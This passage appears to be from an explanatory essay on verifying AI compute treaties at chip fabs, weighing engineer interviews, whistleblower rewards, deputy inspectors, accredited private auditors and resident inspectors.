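In interviews, inspectors would look for violations that employees reveal by accident, because a group of people may struggle to tell the same lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

Service engineers could help check a state's declaration without accusing anyone. An interviewer would ask each engineer which machines they had worked on and where those machines were, then compare the answers with the declaration. It would also be practical to interview all of ASML's engineers, since half an hour a year with each of its 10,000 or so support staff would take 5,000 hours, about three people's working time. Baker and colleagues think it would be impractical to send everyone from a company like TSMC, which has around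 100,000 employees, to interviews.

Whistleblowing and interviews are simple and have precedents, but it is unclear how effective they would be. A violator could use a small, loyal group, tell each member only what they need to know, and watch them closely. Automation may also reduce the number of people who know about the violation. These precautions would probably work even better against service engineers, because a chipmaker doesn't need them as accomplices. It could keep them away from one production line and have its own technicians maintain that line.

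Engineers' anonymity would also be hard to preserve. If only two engineers had worked on a machine, an inspector who asked the fab about it would come close to identifying the source. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence by first asking for clarification, then investigating more closely, and in extreme cases demanding a pause. After a tip from an engineer, the inspectorate should probably skip the request for clarification and add the fab to a batch of randomly chosen visits. This would work only if the inspectorate still made enough random visits to hide one more.

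Wasil and colleagues point out that a whistleblower can lead inspectors to specific evidence they might otherwise overlook. Good tips could spare the inspectorate some fruitless searches for hidden machines but few of its routine visits, which limits the saving.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds two precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview a plant's staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The SEC has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Ten per cent of a €20 million fine would be €2 million, perhaps 20 years' pay for an engineer who could no longer work in the industry. A treaty inspectorate might have no power to impose fines, though, in which case member states would need to set aside money for rewards.

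The same paper suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families, which would matter most to engineers hired locally. It also suggests that the interviewee's country of origin might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That could reassure a Dutch engineer working in Taiwan, but a Chinese engineer working in China probably wouldn't answer frankly with a Chinese official in the room.

### Engineers as deputy inspectors

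An engineer serving as a deputy inspector would decide whether the machine matched the declaration and sign the finding. The inspectorate would train and certify the engineer, and the treaty would provide legal powers to examine the machine and its logs. This arrangement would save the most visits. In the fab with 20 machines, inspectors might come only for occasional spot checks and to seal a machine after a move.

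It would also hand over drawing the conclusion, the only job the IAEA has always refused to delegate. Boeing's experience suggests that legal authority wouldn't free the deputy from commercial pressure either. Chipmakers and host governments would both have more reason to turn the engineer away.

To protect deputies properly, the inspectorate would have to pay them, choose where they worked and make sure they didn't depend on the vendor for their next job. They would then be ordinary inspectors who used to work for ASML. That might be a good way to recruit people who understand the machines, but it would remove most of the saving.

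Private auditors are a possible compromise. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that independent auditors, accredited by the US export-control agency, could inspect exported chips because the agency lacks the staff to do so. No such accreditation system exists yet. An inspectorate for fabs could accredit several firms, let them hire former lithography engineers, and assign the firms to fabs at random. Random assignment was part of a package of reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

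If the inspectorate mainly wants somebody in the fab every day, it could station its own staff there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites this as a model for placing auditors inside AI companies. Placing one resident at each of 80 fabs would take 80 people, plus cover for holidays and illness. That's only slightly more than the 74 inspectors needed for monthly visits, because residents spend far less time travelling. Chipmakers might dislike having a permanent outsider on site, and residents could grow too friendly with their hosts unless the inspectorate moved them every few years. But a resident would be there on most working days, even when no machine needed repair.
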